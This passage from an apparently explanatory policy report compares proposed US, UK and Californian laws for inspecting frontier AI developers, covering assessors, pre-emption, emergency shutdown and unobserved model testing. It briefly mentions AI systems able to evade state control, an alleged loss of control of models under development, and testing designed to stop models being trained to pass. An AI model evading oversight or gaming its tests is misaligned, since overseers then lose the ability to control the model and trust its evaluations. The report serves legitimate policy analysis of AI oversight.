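Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire and pay its assessor, so the assessor would have the same reason to be lenient as an Illinois auditor. The bill addresses this mainly through the assessor's licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An assessor that approved a dangerous model to keep a customer could therefore lose all its customers. Having the government appoint the assessor would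 remove more of the conflict of interest but give officials more work.

There may also be too few people able to do the job. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, supports the June draft but concedes that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". The concession is more credible because the writer belongs to Fathom, an organisation that helped devise the licensed-assessor model. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and officials might interpret this in a way that excludes organisations that gained their experience by working with developers.

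To address the shortage of assessors, the FRONTIER Act would let them subcontract specialist work and require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the market had enough of them. But very large developers would not need an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. If no assessor qualified, this requirement, the strongest part of the bill, would never take effect.

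The spending thresholds address the objection that inspection would burden smaller firms. A company below them would still have to publish reports on its frontier models and disclose serious incidents, but would not have to pay for audits. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training became cheap enough for a small company to build a dangerous model, Congress would have to pass another law to require audits of that company.

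### Federal pre-emption

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, a restriction known as pre-emption. Supporters want to spare developers from following a different law in every state. In exchange, the bill offers stronger assessments than any state's. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the rules.

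The bill does not delay pre-emption, but it gives developers a year to publish a framework and arrange their first audit. If "new" obligations include those in existing state laws, states would have to stop enforcing their framework requirements before the federal ones began. If the word covers only future laws, the Illinois audit requirement might survive, but other states could not adopt similar ones. Congress could avoid both problems by letting each state law lapse only when its federal replacement came into force.

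Pre-emption has critics on both sides. The June draft would have limited pre-emption to three years, but a safety group still complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act's version has no expiry date. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

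No AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, although 11 had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Other federal bills

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is one of two other proposals that focus on stopping AI systems. It followed OpenAI's cyber incident in July 2026. The Act would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Lieu's office says a company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

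In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bill would ban superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced systems until the department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before anyone deployed such a system. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. But requiring approval would give developers the same reason to cooperate that banks and nuclear plants already have, which most of the other drafts would not do.

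### The promised British bill

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election, and the new government repeated the promise that July. Two years later Parliament had not passed such a law. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for a regulator able to compel access to models. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out legislation.

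Narayan could cite the AI Security Institute's record, but the White House's request the following month briefly interrupted the institute's access to American models. By November, ministers had proposed inspection powers, which Parliament could give to the institute or to a separate regulator. A separate regulator would preserve the institute's informal relationship with developers, but the two bodies would compete for the same few engineers.

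### ControlAI's draft

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has drafted a complete British statute, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill would ban AI systems able to overpower or evade the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services and the government. To enforce the ban, it would give officials the most explicit inspection powers of any of these drafts.

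The Home Secretary could authorise an inspector to make a "challenge inspection". The inspector could enter business premises, but not a private home, at a reasonable time without a warrant or a required notice period. Once inside, the inspector could examine equipment and data, copy records, and require documents and explanations.

The section also expressly covers models. The inspector could require access to any AI system, operate and test it, and demand technical help. The inspector could also bar the company from watching the tests or keeping their detailed results, to stop it from training the model to pass them next time. The European Commission's rules on logging have the same purpose. Because the tests could take place on the company's premises, the government would not need its own copy of the weights.

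Another section would let the Home Secretary order a company to preserve records and systems. A suspension notice could stop an activity that might contribute to superintelligence, and an emergency direction could stop one for up to six months even if the company had broken no rule. Obstructing an inspector or ignoring a requirement could lead to an unlimited fine or two years in prison. The government would appoint the inspectors. It would also pay them, since ControlAI proposes no fee for developers.

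The draft would also cover companies that supply computing power. The largest would have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each had used and, where known, for what purpose. Officials could compare this register with what a developer had declared, and might find a training run that the developer had not mentioned.

The draft does not provide for private interviews or specify who must give an explanation. It also does not stop prosecutors from using witnesses' answers against them, as British nuclear law does. This omission is serious because developing superintelligence could carry a life sentence, and an employee partly responsible for a company's offence would also be guilty. An engineer in that position would be unwise to explain anything without a lawyer. The draft does promise immunity for some whistleblowers, but leaves the details to later regulations.

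A more basic difficulty is that the draft combines the inspection powers with a very broad ban. It would make it a crime to pursue automated AI research, which leading developers already do, and Parliament is unlikely to accept that soon. But Parliament could copy the inspection section into a narrower law, because the powers to enter, test and preserve records do not depend on banning the technology.

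### California's Assure Act

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom approved two bills on audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex (2026). State senator Jerry McNerney had proposed a voluntary framework for assessors in SB 813. The bill would have the state set requirements for assessors' expertise, methods and independence, according to McNerney's office. This could increase the supply of qualified assessors, but a voluntary scheme does not oblige developers to admit them.

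On 7 December California legislators introduced a stronger measure, the Assure Act. It would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

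The bill would legally require the arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI began voluntarily, so a company could not end it when the findings became embarrassing. The power to halt training would also let officials act before a model is released, since incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in can happen that early.

Auditors working in a company's building would learn little without the right to read messages, test models and require answers from staff. The AIAIAI.FYI summary does not specify whether they would have these rights, or who would choose and pay the auditors.

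The Assure Act came alongside several related proposals. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns. McNerney proposed the moratorium and a measure requiring continuous oversight by outside evaluators. That measure may be the Assure Act.

Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would make developers publish monthly reports on how they use computing power. If AI research accelerated dangerously, California's emergency services office could limit that research or delay a company's internal use of a new model, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). An independent organisation would verify the monthly reports, and the bill would cover only the five fastest-moving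 developers (The San Francisco Focal, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). A company would no longer be able to drop a check on its computing power, as Anthropic did during METR's assessment.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports Becker's bill. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of models under development and failed to disclose this promptly. The lawsuit may eventually give him access to internal records, but an auditor already inside the company could have seen them much earlier.

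The main obstacles are expertise and federal law. The emergency services office would need people who could tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, and would have to compete for them with the companies it supervised. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it as drafted, would probably block the Assure Act's audit requirement. Newsom has called for mandatory outside oversight, but he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign any of these bills.

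### The drafts compared

| Proposal | Test the model | Obtain documents | Question staff | Enter premises | Who appoints the inspector | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, including weights | Technical material | No | No | Energy Department | Government |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Government, or a private tester it authorises | Unclear |
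| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as "systems" | Yes | Access to staff, who need not answer | No express right | Developer; the largest must choose a licensed assessor | Developer |
| ControlAI's draft | Yes, unobserved | Yes | Explanations only | Yes, except homes | Home Secretary | Government |
| Assure Act | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Auditors would work inside | Unclear | Unclear |

### The release-decision case

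ControlAI's draft bill gives inspectors the strongest powers. If Parliament had passed it, and the developer whose managers cut the tests short had built its model in London, inspectors could have used those powers to investigate the developer.

The draft would require developers to take precautions against improving certain dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems. If the missing tests concerned one of these skills, an inspector could visit to check whether the company had taken the precautions. If they concerned something else, such as bad medical advice, the inspector would probably have no grounds to investigate.

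If there were grounds, the Home Secretary could order the company to preserve its messages and test logs. The inspector could then arrive unannounced, copy them, and require the company to explain why the tests had stopped. The company might try to answer through a lawyer. The inspector could argue that the engineer or the executive had to explain in person, but could not insist on seeing either alone. The safety lead might speak more freely, particularly if the promised whistleblower rules were in force.

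The inspector could run the missing tests on the company's machines without its staff present. If the results suggested a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could order the company to withdraw the model for up to six months. A manager who blocked the inspection could go to prison. But the public might learn little, because the Home Secretary could disclose only general conclusions from the tests.

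If the developer had built the model entirely in San Francisco, its conduct would fall outside the draft's offences, and a British inspector could not enter its offices there. The FRONTIER Act would cover it. If the developer were very large, its assessor could request the messages, the test records and access to all three employees, and the company could be fined up to $1 million for each day it refused. The assessor could probably run the missing tests too. But unless the danger was both catastrophic and imminent, the model could stay on sale while the company wrote its response.
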